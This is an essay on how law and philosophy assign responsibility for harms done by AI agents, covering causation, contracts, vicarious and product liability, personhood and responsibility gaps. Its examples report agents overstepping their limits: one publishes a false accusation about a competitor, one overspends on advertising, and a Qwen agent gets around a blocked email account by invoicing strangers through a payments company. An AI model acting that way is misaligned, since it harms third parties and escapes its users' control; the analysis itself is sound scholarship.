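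Suppose an expert runs the printmaker's agent 1,000 times from the same starting point, and it publishes a false accusation in 20 of the runs. When the expert adds a line telling it to make no claims about competitors, the number falls to 5. The line prevents three-quarters of the accusations, so leaving it out more probably than not caused the real accusation, which meets the civil standard of proof. If the number had fallen only to 15, the rival would probably fail to prove causation. The method works only if the same version of the model is still available and the expert knows what the agent had read by the time it wrote the post.

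That information may not exist. Under *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), where the defendant's own breach of duty makes something hard to prove, English courts judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. The employer in that case should have measured the noise on its ships but had not, so a former seaman's widow could not prove how loud it had been. The Taskforce suggests taking the same approach where a company that built an AI application ought to have recorded its inputs, or where a professional ought to have written down why she trusted its output. Enyo Law advises lawyers to consider early whether evidence such as audit logs and testing records exists and how to preserve it.

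This approach applies only where the defendant should have kept the record. Nobody has a duty to record what a horse sees, so the rider who could not prove what had startled his horse could not have relied on this approach. It also does not help much when the log is complete but nobody can tell from it why the model acted as it did, because no breach of duty caused the gap in the evidence.

The Taskforce points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* for gaps in scientific knowledge. Men had breathed in asbestos while working for several employers, and no one could show scientifically which exposure had caused their cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this rule outside personal injury, so the printmaker's rival could not rely on it.

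The Taskforce also discusses harm caused by more than one careless act. *New tech old law* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, which discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. If neither amount would have done so alone, both plants are causes under the ordinary but-for test. The test is harder to apply if there are three plants and the discharge from any two would have been enough, because the river would still have been polluted if any one plant had discharged nothing. English courts can avoid the result that no plant is a cause by asking whether each one materially contributed to the damage. That approach could matter if several people's agents repeated the same false accusation.

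### If surprises are to be expected

The printmaker could argue that nobody can predict what an AI agent will do, so she could not have foreseen its accusation. The rival could reply that everyone knows agents do surprising things, so the printmaker should have foreseen it. If both arguments work, foreseeability cannot be used to decide whether she was at fault.

Her argument is wrong because, as with the dog and the cyclist, only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. Nobody at Knight could easily have predicted that moving a counter in 2005 would lead to wrong orders one morning in 2012, but sending wrong orders was the kind of event the market access rule was meant to prevent.

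The rival's argument fails if he describes the kind of act too broadly. A reasonable person can do little with "it might do something strange", whereas "it might publish something false about a competitor" is a reason to check any post that names one. A sensible rule is that a description is specific enough if a careful person would know from it what to do differently. Even the vaguest warning supports a few general precautions, such as a spending cap and a way to stop the agent. The invoices that the Qwen agent sent to strangers are a harder case. Few people would have thought beforehand that it might use a payments company to get around a blocked email account, but sending unwanted messages to strangers was a foreseeable kind of act. Anyone who has read about that trial can now foresee the invoices as well.

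Someone who foresees a harm is liable for it only if she also failed to take a precaution that was worth taking. In 1947 Learned Hand, the judge who had written about photographers, gave a formula for this, under which a person is careless if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose, as before, that the printmaker's agent publishes 300 posts and one in a thousand contains a damaging false claim. If each false claim does $5,000 of damage, the expected harm is 0.3 × $5,000, or $1,500. Reading every post for half a minute would take her two and a half hours, so if reading would catch the false claims, leaving the posts unread is careless unless her time is worth more than $600 an hour. English judges weigh the same considerations less formally. Real cases rarely supply such exact figures, but the formula shows why people would not be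 liable for everything even if everything were foreseeable.

### Faster than anyone can read

Someone can spend half a minute checking each of 300 posts, but not each of 300,000. In his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026), Vos warned that people take far longer to absorb a machine's conclusions than the machine takes to reach them. He predicted that a judge faced with 1,000 machine-made recommendations would end up approving them under the pressure of time and money. It seems unfair to blame someone for not checking when checking is impossible.

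Knight's case suggests that this objection is weaker than it looks. Nobody could have read 1,500 trades a second, so the market access rule instead required limits that would block the orders automatically. Knight had a $2 million limit, but it wasn't connected to anything. Staff also missed warnings that came only about once a minute for an hour and a half. When a process runs too fast for people to watch every step, the duty of care shifts towards setting it up with automatic limits and a small number of alerts that someone will read.

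The objection is stronger for an AI agent because a program can compare a number with a limit but can't so easily tell whether a sentence about a rival is true. A second AI model could check the posts, but it might make the same mistakes as the first, especially if both came from the same developer. The printmaker could also slow the agent down by holding every post that names a person or a business until she has read it, and letting the rest go out at once. A print shop would lose very little by this, though a trading firm that delayed its orders by a day would lose its business. A court can ask whether someone who chose to run an agent faster than anyone could check it acted reasonably.

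Any fault of hers could also matter if she claimed compensation from the developer for the $2,000 her agent wasted on advertising. Their contract would probably decide the claim. If it did not, the developer could plead contributory negligence, which reduces a claimant's damages to reflect her share of the fault. Pinsent Masons quotes the Taskforce's example of a user who fails "to intervene when errors first emerged". Someone who does not look at her agent for 30 days will find it hard to rebut that argument.

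A more careful printmaker might test the agent, cap its spending, hold back the risky posts and check her messages every evening, and the agent might still harm her rival in some new way. She would then have taken reasonable care, so he could not recover from her in negligence. He could not hold her vicariously liable either, because in English law an AI system is not a person who can commit a wrong. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce as saying that "the risk of harm lies where it falls", which here means that the rival would bear the loss.

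## Whose act it is: contracts, employers and agents that are not persons

The printmaker will probably have to pay for the advertising her agent bought, however careful she was, because under contract law she owes the price if the purchase counts as hers. Employers are in a similar position when an employee injures someone at work. Rules of this kind assign the process's act to a person whether or not that person was at fault.

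### Contracts that nobody read

Contract law has never depended much on what people privately intend. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia man said he was joking when he signed a paper agreeing to sell his farm. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. Gervais and Nay (2026) extend the point to software in *The Phantom Agent*, where they argue that the intention behind an automated contract is "supplied by the decision to deploy the system for transactional purposes".

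American statutes have taken this approach for a quarter of a century. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14 (West Virginia Legislature, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*), two parties' programs can make a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did or the terms they reached. A person can also make a contract with a program, for example by buying a train ticket online.

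Section 14 establishes that a contract can exist, but not whose contract it is. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, and the official commentary counts her program's actions as hers. The E-SIGN Act, a federal statute from 2000, also upholds contracts that programs make if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that this condition leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

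Under the 1999 Act, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website can often undo the order if the site gave her no chance to correct the error. There is no comparable rule for someone whose own program makes the error, so the printmaker would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

### When the action is a surprise

In July 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model rules for international trade, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on how to attribute what an automated system does. If they have not agreed, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose", and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this.

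The official guide published with the Model Law (UNCITRAL, 2025) explains that the user is whoever has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't need to know the individual steps. According to the guide, the Model Law refers to a system's "actions" and avoids the word "decision" so as not to imply that the system has a will of its own.

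A business that uses an automated system therefore starts out bearing the risk of whatever the system does. Article 8, which is optional for countries that enact the Model Law, reduces this risk. The other party can't rely on an action if two conditions hold:

1. The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

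This covers surprising results from systems that work as designed, as well as programming errors and outside interference. According to the guide, the drafters had in mind outcomes so unwelcome that the user would have refused the contract or insisted on fundamentally different terms.

Suppose the printmaker's country had enacted both articles. The advertising would count as her purchase, since she deployed the agent and would have kept the profits. To avoid paying, she would first have to show that she could not reasonably have expected her agent to pay ten times the usual price. The seller could reply that agents are known to spend badly on advertising, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the Andon Labs trial. The second condition would be harder for her to meet, because the seller saw only a customer who accepted the listed price. She would have a much better case if the agent had told the seller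 that its limit was $50 per advertisement and then accepted one at $500.

If many agents buy carelessly, a seller could list an absurd price and wait for one of them to accept it. Article 8 would also discourage this, because the seller would know that the agent's user did not expect the purchase, which would make the second condition easy to meet. In the cryptocurrency case *Quoine*, the price was 250 times the market rate, and that alone might have been enough warning.

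Businesses can also agree beforehand on what happens when a system makes an error. Some trading platforms have rules for reversing erroneous trades. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a working draft by Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), is meant to give other businesses standard terms for automated contracts. The printmaker is unlikely to have negotiated such terms with the seller.

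### Air Canada's chatbot

On the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. But a page it linked to said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price, then applied for the reduction. Air Canada refused, although a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

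In Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member said the airline was in effect claiming that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", and called this "a remarkable submission". He thought it should be obvious that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. A press account quoted in California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) attributes the member's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline.

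However, he awarded damages for negligent misrepresentation rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise as a contract. Negligent misrepresentation requires a statement to be careless as well as misleading. His finding of carelessness takes up one short paragraph. The airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, and had provided no information about what kind of chatbot it was. Moffatt received 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

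The tribunal attributed the chatbot's statement to Air Canada and then found fault, inferring carelessness from little more than the error itself. An airline that could prove it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, but proof of testing would not release it from a contract. This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, but the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a similar view of English law. According to Whittaker, the taskforce concluded that a company that presents a chatbot as speaking on its behalf will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation.

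### Employers and hospitals

Vicarious liability, which makes a courier firm pay for its driver's carelessness, has limits. English courts ask whether the wrongdoer was an employee, or in a similar position, and whether the wrong was closely connected with the work the employer gave him. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an auditor who published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a grudge against the company rather than doing its business.

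According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the Taskforce's reasoning, an employer can be vicariously liable only for another legal person who is liable for the harm. An AI system is neither a legal person nor liable, so a business cannot be vicariously liable for what its AI agent does. It can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who uses an AI system carelessly.

Oddly, a company can therefore make itself harder to sue by replacing a worker with an AI system. If a warehouse worker carelessly drives a forklift over a visitor's foot, the company pays, however well it trained him. If an AI system makes the same mistake, the visitor must prove that some person was careless or that the forklift was defective, even though the injury is the same and the company still gets the benefit of the work.

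English law covers some of these cases through non-delegable duties. Someone who owes such a duty can delegate the work but stays responsible for how it is done. Employers owe their staff a safe system of work, and hospitals owe their patients proper treatment. Mandagere describes the Taskforce's example of an NHS Trust that uses a developer's diagnostic tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the Trust can't escape liability by blaming the developer, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care it has undertaken to provide. Mishcon de Reya adds that the Trust is likely to be liable even if it was not careless in allowing the tool to be used. According to Mills & Reeve, the Trust may then seek a contribution from the developer.

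The Taskforce's example is easier than some that will follow, because the developer was at fault. The leading English case, *Woodland v Swimming Teachers Association* (2013), concerned a schoolgirl who suffered a brain injury in a swimming lesson that her school had entrusted to contractors. The Supreme Court said the duty made the school answerable for the contractors' negligence. A hospital may therefore have no negligence to answer for if a diagnostic tool makes an error that no careful developer could have prevented. Extending the duty to such errors would make hospitals guarantee that their software never harms a patient, which is a guarantee they don't give for their doctors.

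These duties usually protect people who already depend on the defendant. The printmaker's rival is not her patient, pupil or employee, so he can't rely on such a duty.

### Can a prompt limit an agent's authority?

A human representative can bind an employer only within limits. Suppose a gallery owner tells her buyer to spend no more than $500 on any painting, and he agrees to pay a dealer $5,000. He had no actual authority, but if she had introduced him to dealers as her buyer without mentioning a limit, he had apparent authority, and she must pay. If he had neither kind of authority, the dealer can't claim the price from her, but may have a claim against him for pretending to have it.

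AI agents fit this scheme badly, despite their name. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that the common law doesn't recognise them as agents, and quotes a 2006 text that calls computer programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". On this view, a prompt is more like a setting on a machine than a grant of authority, and if the AI agent ignores it, the user bears the cost of the malfunction. The paper also suggests treating agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous systems. Even if agency law applied, a seller who dealt with an AI agent that lacked authority would have nobody to claim against, because the agent has no money.

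A prompt can still partly serve as a limit on authority. If the printmaker writes "pay no more than $50 for an advertisement", that is good evidence of what she expected. But it helps her against the seller only if the seller knew about the limit or should have guessed it, just as the gallery owner's private instruction doesn't affect a dealer who has never heard of it. Article 8 and the rule on apparent authority lead to much the same result.

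A list of permissions is stronger if code enforces it. For example, an agent with a $50 card limit can't complete a $500 purchase. But permissions can also count against the person who grants them. The printmaker gave her agent an email account in the shop's name and a way to pay, which makes its purchases look like hers. Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies to consider which credentials and instructions they give an agent and how they present its authority to others.

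The printmaker would probably still have to pay if her agent were treated as a human manager. A manager whose job is to sell prints has implied authority to advertise them. If he pays too much for advertising, he has made a bad bargain but has not exceeded his authority.

A user also cannot authorise everything her agent might do. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which an online marketplace complained that an AI browser agent had entered password-protected areas through customers' accounts. The customers had given the agent permission, but the court provisionally found that this was not necessarily enough. It issued an injunction, which is on hold pending an appeal.

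Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a "legal attribution gap": for every act, the law must establish which legal person an agent was acting for and whether that person had delegated authority for it, but existing technical protocols don't supply these answers as fast as agents act. Suppose the printmaker's agent starts a second agent, which buys advertising from the seller's agent. Article 7 would probably treat the purchase as hers, but the seller might have trouble proving that the second agent was working for her.

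### Status, attribution and governance

Gervais and Nay think that arguments about responsibility for AI often conflate three matters. Status is whether something is a legal person. Attribution is how the law assigns an act or an intention to someone. Governance covers practical arrangements such as liability rules, regulation and insurance. The law can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company without giving the system any status. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) quotes a line on this point, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." The law already attributes conduct this way with automated contracts.

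They also propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. These are:

- how far the system went beyond what a person directed
- how persistently it pursued its goal
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where somebody deployed it, and whether the setting was risky or the users vulnerable

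Lee and colleagues point out that no court has yet adopted these factors as a test. The fourth is the most doubtful, because an agent's conduct doesn't become more purposeful when people can't explain it. Nobody would call an unexplained elevator failure intentional. Opacity may be a good reason to make the company that chose an opaque system bear the loss, but a court could give that reason without mentioning intention.

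Separating status from attribution is more convincing, though it works better for contracts than for wrongs. Gervais and Nay list employers' vicarious liability among the doctrines that already attribute an AI system's conduct to people. The UK Taskforce thinks this doctrine can't apply, because the system lacks the status of a person. Gervais and Nay accept that some doctrines will need to change. A legislature could extend vicarious liability by making a business liable for its AI system's conduct whenever it would have been liable for an employee who did the same thing.

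### Barring the excuse that the AI did it

Under the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Baker Botts notes that the rule, enacted by Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Senate Rules Committee knew of no case in which this defence had succeeded, so the law mainly stops defendants from using it in future. Business groups feared that it might also prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The final text preserves other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

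If the printmaker's rival sued her for negligence in California, he would still have to prove duty, carelessness and causation. She couldn't defend herself by saying that the agent had acted on its own, but she could argue that nobody could have foreseen an accusation of this kind, or that the developer was mostly to blame.

A forbidden defence may be hard to distinguish from permitted evidence. Suppose she argues that the agent would have published the accusation even if she had told it not to mention competitors. This sounds like the excuse that the AI did it, but it is also ordinary evidence that omitting the instruction made no difference. The statute should probably allow the argument, because otherwise people would be liable for harm that their carelessness did not cause.

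US Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers. Its examples include "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone then uses for a crime. The order treats the agent as the criminal's instrument, but it creates no new offence and gives victims no right to sue. Prosecutors must still prove the state of mind that existing statutes require, so the order would not change the printmaker's position if her agent guessed her rival's password on its own.

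### Liability for defective software

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. In Britain this will rarely help someone harmed by an AI agent. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers AI in physical products such as robots but probably not pure software. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

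The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider a product's ability to learn or acquire new features after sale. A manufacturer can also remain liable for defects that arise from updates it controls, or from its failure to provide updates needed for safety.

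The Directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or its causal link to the harm, provided the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

These rules move responsibility towards the developer, but they don't make it responsible for every harmful act. A claimant must still prove a defect, and surprising behaviour is not necessarily a defect, since people may not be entitled to expect an AI agent to be free of all errors. A manufacturer may also have a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although countries can restrict this defence.

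The Directive wouldn't help the printmaker or her rival, because it doesn't cover damage to a reputation or purely financial loss such as the wasted $2,000. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and some damage to property and data. The EU proposed a separate directive on AI liability, which might have helped in some of the remaining cases, but dropped it.

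### Making the agent a legal person

Some people think the simplest solution is to make the agent itself legally responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. A legal person doesn't need a mind or a body. Companies have neither, but they can own property, make contracts and be sued.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues for a new entity because agents can merge, split and disappear quickly, so a victim may not know which one caused the harm. A registered entity, like the A-corp proposed in *How to Count AIs*, would give the victim an identifiable defendant. Brensing (2026) also defends personhood as a practical tool, whether or not AI systems have moral status, and proposes testing it through European limited companies. Gervais and Nay point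 out that in several American states an AI system can already operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight.

There is also a moral argument for making AI systems legal persons. *Tool or Colleague?* recounts that the legal scholar Lawrence Solum was uneasy that refusing AI systems rights because of what they are resembles the reasoning of slave owners, although he eventually rejected the comparison. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suspect that denying personhood to autonomous agents would only preserve a special status for biological creatures. But this argument depends on whether the systems have interests that deserve protection, and a company can be a useful legal person without them.

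Legal personhood seems unnecessary for contracts. Chopra and White, in *Artificial Agents*, conclude that the law can explain agreements made by artificial agents without treating the agents as persons, and American statutes have done so since 1999. Personhood could make matters worse when an agent harms strangers. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Tom Grant, whom *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) cites, warn that people could shield themselves behind autonomous proxies. Idaho and Utah have passed laws declaring that AI is not a legal person.

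The comparison with companies also overlooks their human officers. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted in law through human officeholders, whom courts can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may act with no identifiable human in that position, and registering it as a person would not supply one. Rajagopalan therefore considers personhood neither necessary nor sufficient. A law could require every registered agent to have a human officer, but accountability would then come mostly from that requirement rather than from the agent's new status.

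Personhood has one advantage that these replies tend to leave out. If an AI agent could commit a legal wrong, its user could be vicariously liable for it, and the visitor to the automated warehouse could claim against the company again. A statute that treated the system's act as an employee's would do the same without creating a new person. Under either approach, courts would need a standard for when the system had acted wrongly. They could compare an AI forklift driver with a careful human one, but an agent that sends 300,000 messages in an afternoon has no obvious human counterpart.

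## Moral responsibility and the argument that no one is to blame

A court could make the printmaker pay for her agent's false accusation under a rule like the one for keeping tigers, but that would not show that she had done anything wrong. If she had taken every reasonable precaution, it would be hard to say what she deserved blame for. Some philosophers conclude that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be nobody to blame.

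### A lift, a robot dog and a bomber

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). On his account, we normally hold the operator responsible if a machine does what its manual describes, and the manufacturer if it does something else. The operator can learn from the manual what to expect, which gives her control. This arrangement fails for a machine that changes its own program after delivery. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and then leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had adapted to the building and that nobody could have predicted the delay. He also imagines a robot dog that learns to gallop because it saves battery, and then runs into a child. Matthias adds that a machine that learns by trial and error has to make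 some errors, so an error doesn't prove that anyone built it badly.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) describes a case where it is harder to accept that no one is to blame. An aircraft that chooses its own targets has bombed enemy soldiers who had laid down their weapons. It did not malfunction, and may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the programmers if they warned the buyers that this could happen, or if the aircraft had learned to make choices they could not predict. He also thinks it unfair to blame the officer who sent the aircraft, since she did not choose the target. That leaves the aircraft, but punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to bear the blame for them. He believes a war can be just only if we can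 fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be unethical.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what a learning machine does, or can foresee it.
3. The machine itself can't deserve blame.
4. So when a learning machine does harm, nobody deserves blame for it.

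Matthias was writing about machines that keep learning while people use them. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent runs, but the agent's notes, the emails it reads and the replies it gets all affect what it does next. Krook applies the argument to AI agents on the grounds that no user, developer, deployer or third party completely controls one.

A harm can have nobody to blame without leaving a responsibility gap. Matthias also describes a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, there is a sandstorm, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He says nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. The late lift seems much the same, since people put up with bad luck all the time. Sparrow's bomber is different because killing soldiers who have surrendered looks like a crime, and people expect someone to be responsible for a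 crime.

### Owing an answer without being at fault

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver said the death had nothing to do with him, most people would find him callous. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the driver owes the child's family an answer even though he deserves no blame. Kiener holds that a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or helped cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The answer can be short. The driver might explain that he took care, that this was not enough, and that he is sorry.

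The printmaker owes her rival an answer by this test, however careful she was, and so do the people who developed the model. Kiener thinks such cases will be typical of AI. In one of his examples, an engineer writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect clear road, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear road. The car's owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because the software's mistake and the poor grip occur together, and the engineer and the owner both have to answer for it. Testers, regulators and safety consultants may have to as well. Kiener therefore expects AI to leave us with too many responsible people, not too few. Victims can't question all of them, and it would be arbitrary to pick one or two.

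A partial solution is for someone to volunteer. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have both argued that a suitably placed person can take responsibility just by declaring that she does. This might seem to create responsibility out of nothing, but Kiener now replies that the person was already answerable, and her declaration merely allows others to single her out without treating her unfairly. This seems right, but it works only for answerability. A manager who announces that she will take the blame for whatever the company's agents do has promised to face the victims, but her promise doesn't make her careless.

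*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) mentions two related proposals. Daniel Tigard, who denies that there is a gap, emphasises a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong. Trystan Goetze bases vicarious responsibility on "moral entanglement". On this view, designers are so bound up with their systems that they ought to take responsibility for them even when they are not to blame, as parents apologise when their child breaks a neighbour's window.

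These proposals show that victims may have a claim on people who did not control the harm, but not that those people deserve blame. They therefore don't refute the premise about control if it concerns only blame. Kiener suspects that a fair practice of answering for harm would leave little need for blame, except where the answers revealed a fault. This is plausible for the printmaker, whose rival might be content with a retraction and an honest explanation, but much less so for the bombed soldiers. Sparrow thinks their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what that person's reasons were. The officer can explain why she sent the aircraft, but she had no reason for killing those men.

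*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep running after its owner has died, or that someone may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies. Only the first case could be a real gap in responsibility. In the second, someone is responsible, but the victim can't find out who.

### Blaming the drunk driver for drinking

A man who has drunk a bottle of whisky may be unable to control his car or notice a cyclist. If he hits the cyclist, we still blame him, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. They trace blame for a harm back to an earlier choice that the person controlled, if the person could foresee where it might lead.

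Tracing is the most effective reply to the claim that nobody controls or foresees what a learning machine does. That claim is often true at the moment the machine acts, but somebody chose earlier to build it, sell it or leave it running. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. He calls this a different point, but it is the one that matters for finding someone to blame.

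In another footnote, Matthias argues that statistics can't determine who is responsible, because knowing that 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't rule out errors. But the drunk driver also had only statistics to go on. Most people who drive home drunk arrive safely, and he could not have known that he would hit anyone. If a raised risk is enough to blame him, a known rate of false accusations can be enough to blame someone who lets an agent publish without review.

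Sparrow considers a version of this reply. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she remains responsible if they do. Sparrow accepts the comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but rejects it for weapons that really choose their own targets, because he thinks nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent chooses. We don't apply that principle to people. A general who sends a unit with a record of murdering prisoners to guard a prison camp deserves blame for the murders that follow, even though each soldier made his own choice. Schulzke makes a similar reply to Sparrow in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to determine responsibility for what autonomous weapons do.

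Tracing works only if the person made an earlier bad choice. If someone had secretly put alcohol in the driver's lemonade, the driver would have made no such choice. Neither has a printmaker who took every reasonable precaution. Nobody lied in her case, though her agent's accusation may look like a lie and so make someone seem to blame. Tracing therefore makes responsibility gaps much rarer than Matthias and Sparrow suggest, but doesn't rule them out.

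### Meaningful human control

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that for people to remain responsible for what an autonomous system does, the system must be under "meaningful human control". Such control has two conditions, which *Human-controllable AI* (2025) derives from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions. Neither condition requires anyone to direct the system step by step.

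The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the moral reasons of the people it works for. We could test the printmaker's agent by imagining different facts and asking whether its behaviour would change as she would want. Suppose it has drafted a post saying that her rival sells forgeries. If it would drop the post on learning that the prints are genuine, it is tracking a reason she cares about. If it would publish the post anyway because such posts sell prints, it is responding to her goal but not to her moral reasons.

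Under the tracing condition, whatever the system does must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and accept that she is responsible for what it does, which is more than the drunk driver's case requires. The printmaker would not meet this condition if she believed that the agent could only send emails, or if she assumed that the developer was responsible for anything it published.

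Under this standard, someone who approves 300 posts without reading them lacks control over them, even though she has the final say on each, because her reasons affect none of them. She could have control while asleep if her agent reliably did what she would have wanted for reasons she would have accepted. Cao adapts this tracking condition to authorship by requiring that a person's reasons shape a work.

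The standard is more useful for designing systems than for assigning blame afterwards. When an agent does something its user would have hated, tracking has usually already failed, so the system was not under her meaningful control. Whether she deserves blame depends on whether she should have known that it might fail, which is again a question of tracing in the drunk driver's sense. An organisation might also try to meet the tracing condition on paper by appointing a "responsible person" who neither understands the system nor has the power to stop it.

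Responsibility can also be missing in ways that have little to do with blame. Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, argues that AI creates gaps in accountability and in "active responsibility", but not in culpability. Roughly, nobody may be able to explain what the system did, and the people around it may not see preventing harm as their job. A developer could fix the second problem by assigning someone to prevent harm.

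### Blaming a machine, or a company

Sparrow excuses the machine because he thinks punishment must make its target suffer. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection to military robots, and argues against it. The suffering requirement also seems too strict for companies. People blame companies and courts fine them, even though a company can't feel pain.

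The philosopher Christian List compares AI systems to organized groups, such as companies, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He and Philip Pettit had earlier argued that a group is fit to bear responsibility if it faces a morally significant choice, can form a judgment about its options, and has the control to act on that judgment. A company can meet these conditions through its committees and procedures, and List tentatively suggests that an AI system could too. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents, or if someone else had agreed to take on the liability.

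Some agents already produce something that resembles a moral judgment. Before the Qwen agent in the Bottleneck Labs trial billed strangers, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive. But recorded reasoning is weak evidence that a system understands why the answer matters. An agent running on rented computers is also harder to blame than a company because it has no managers of its own who can feel ashamed, change policies and pay victims.

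Even if an AI agent could deserve blame, the people involved would not deserve any less. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's remark that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two people each fire a fatal bullet at the same victim, neither is less guilty because the other also fired.

List's comparison is more useful for judging the developer than for judging the agent. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sailed from Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Crew members and managers on shore had made mistakes, but no individual's failings seem to match the scale of the disaster. It makes sense to blame the company as well. An AI developer might likewise deserve blame for releasing a model that slanders people, even if each employee made only a small and understandable mistake.

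### Would a gap be so bad?

Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes people who doubt that gaps exist, people who accept them without much concern, and people who think we should worry. Most of the replies so far belong to the first group. Peter Königs (2022) raises similar doubts, but also asks why a gap would be bad if there were one.

Königs is not convinced by the common worry that people will take less care if nobody can blame them. The law gives his view some support, since liability without fault can encourage care even when blame would be unfair. He also disputes Sparrow's principle about just wars. A government that replaced careless human bombers with more accurate machines might kill far fewer civilians, and it would be strange to prefer the larger number of deaths because someone could be blamed for each one.

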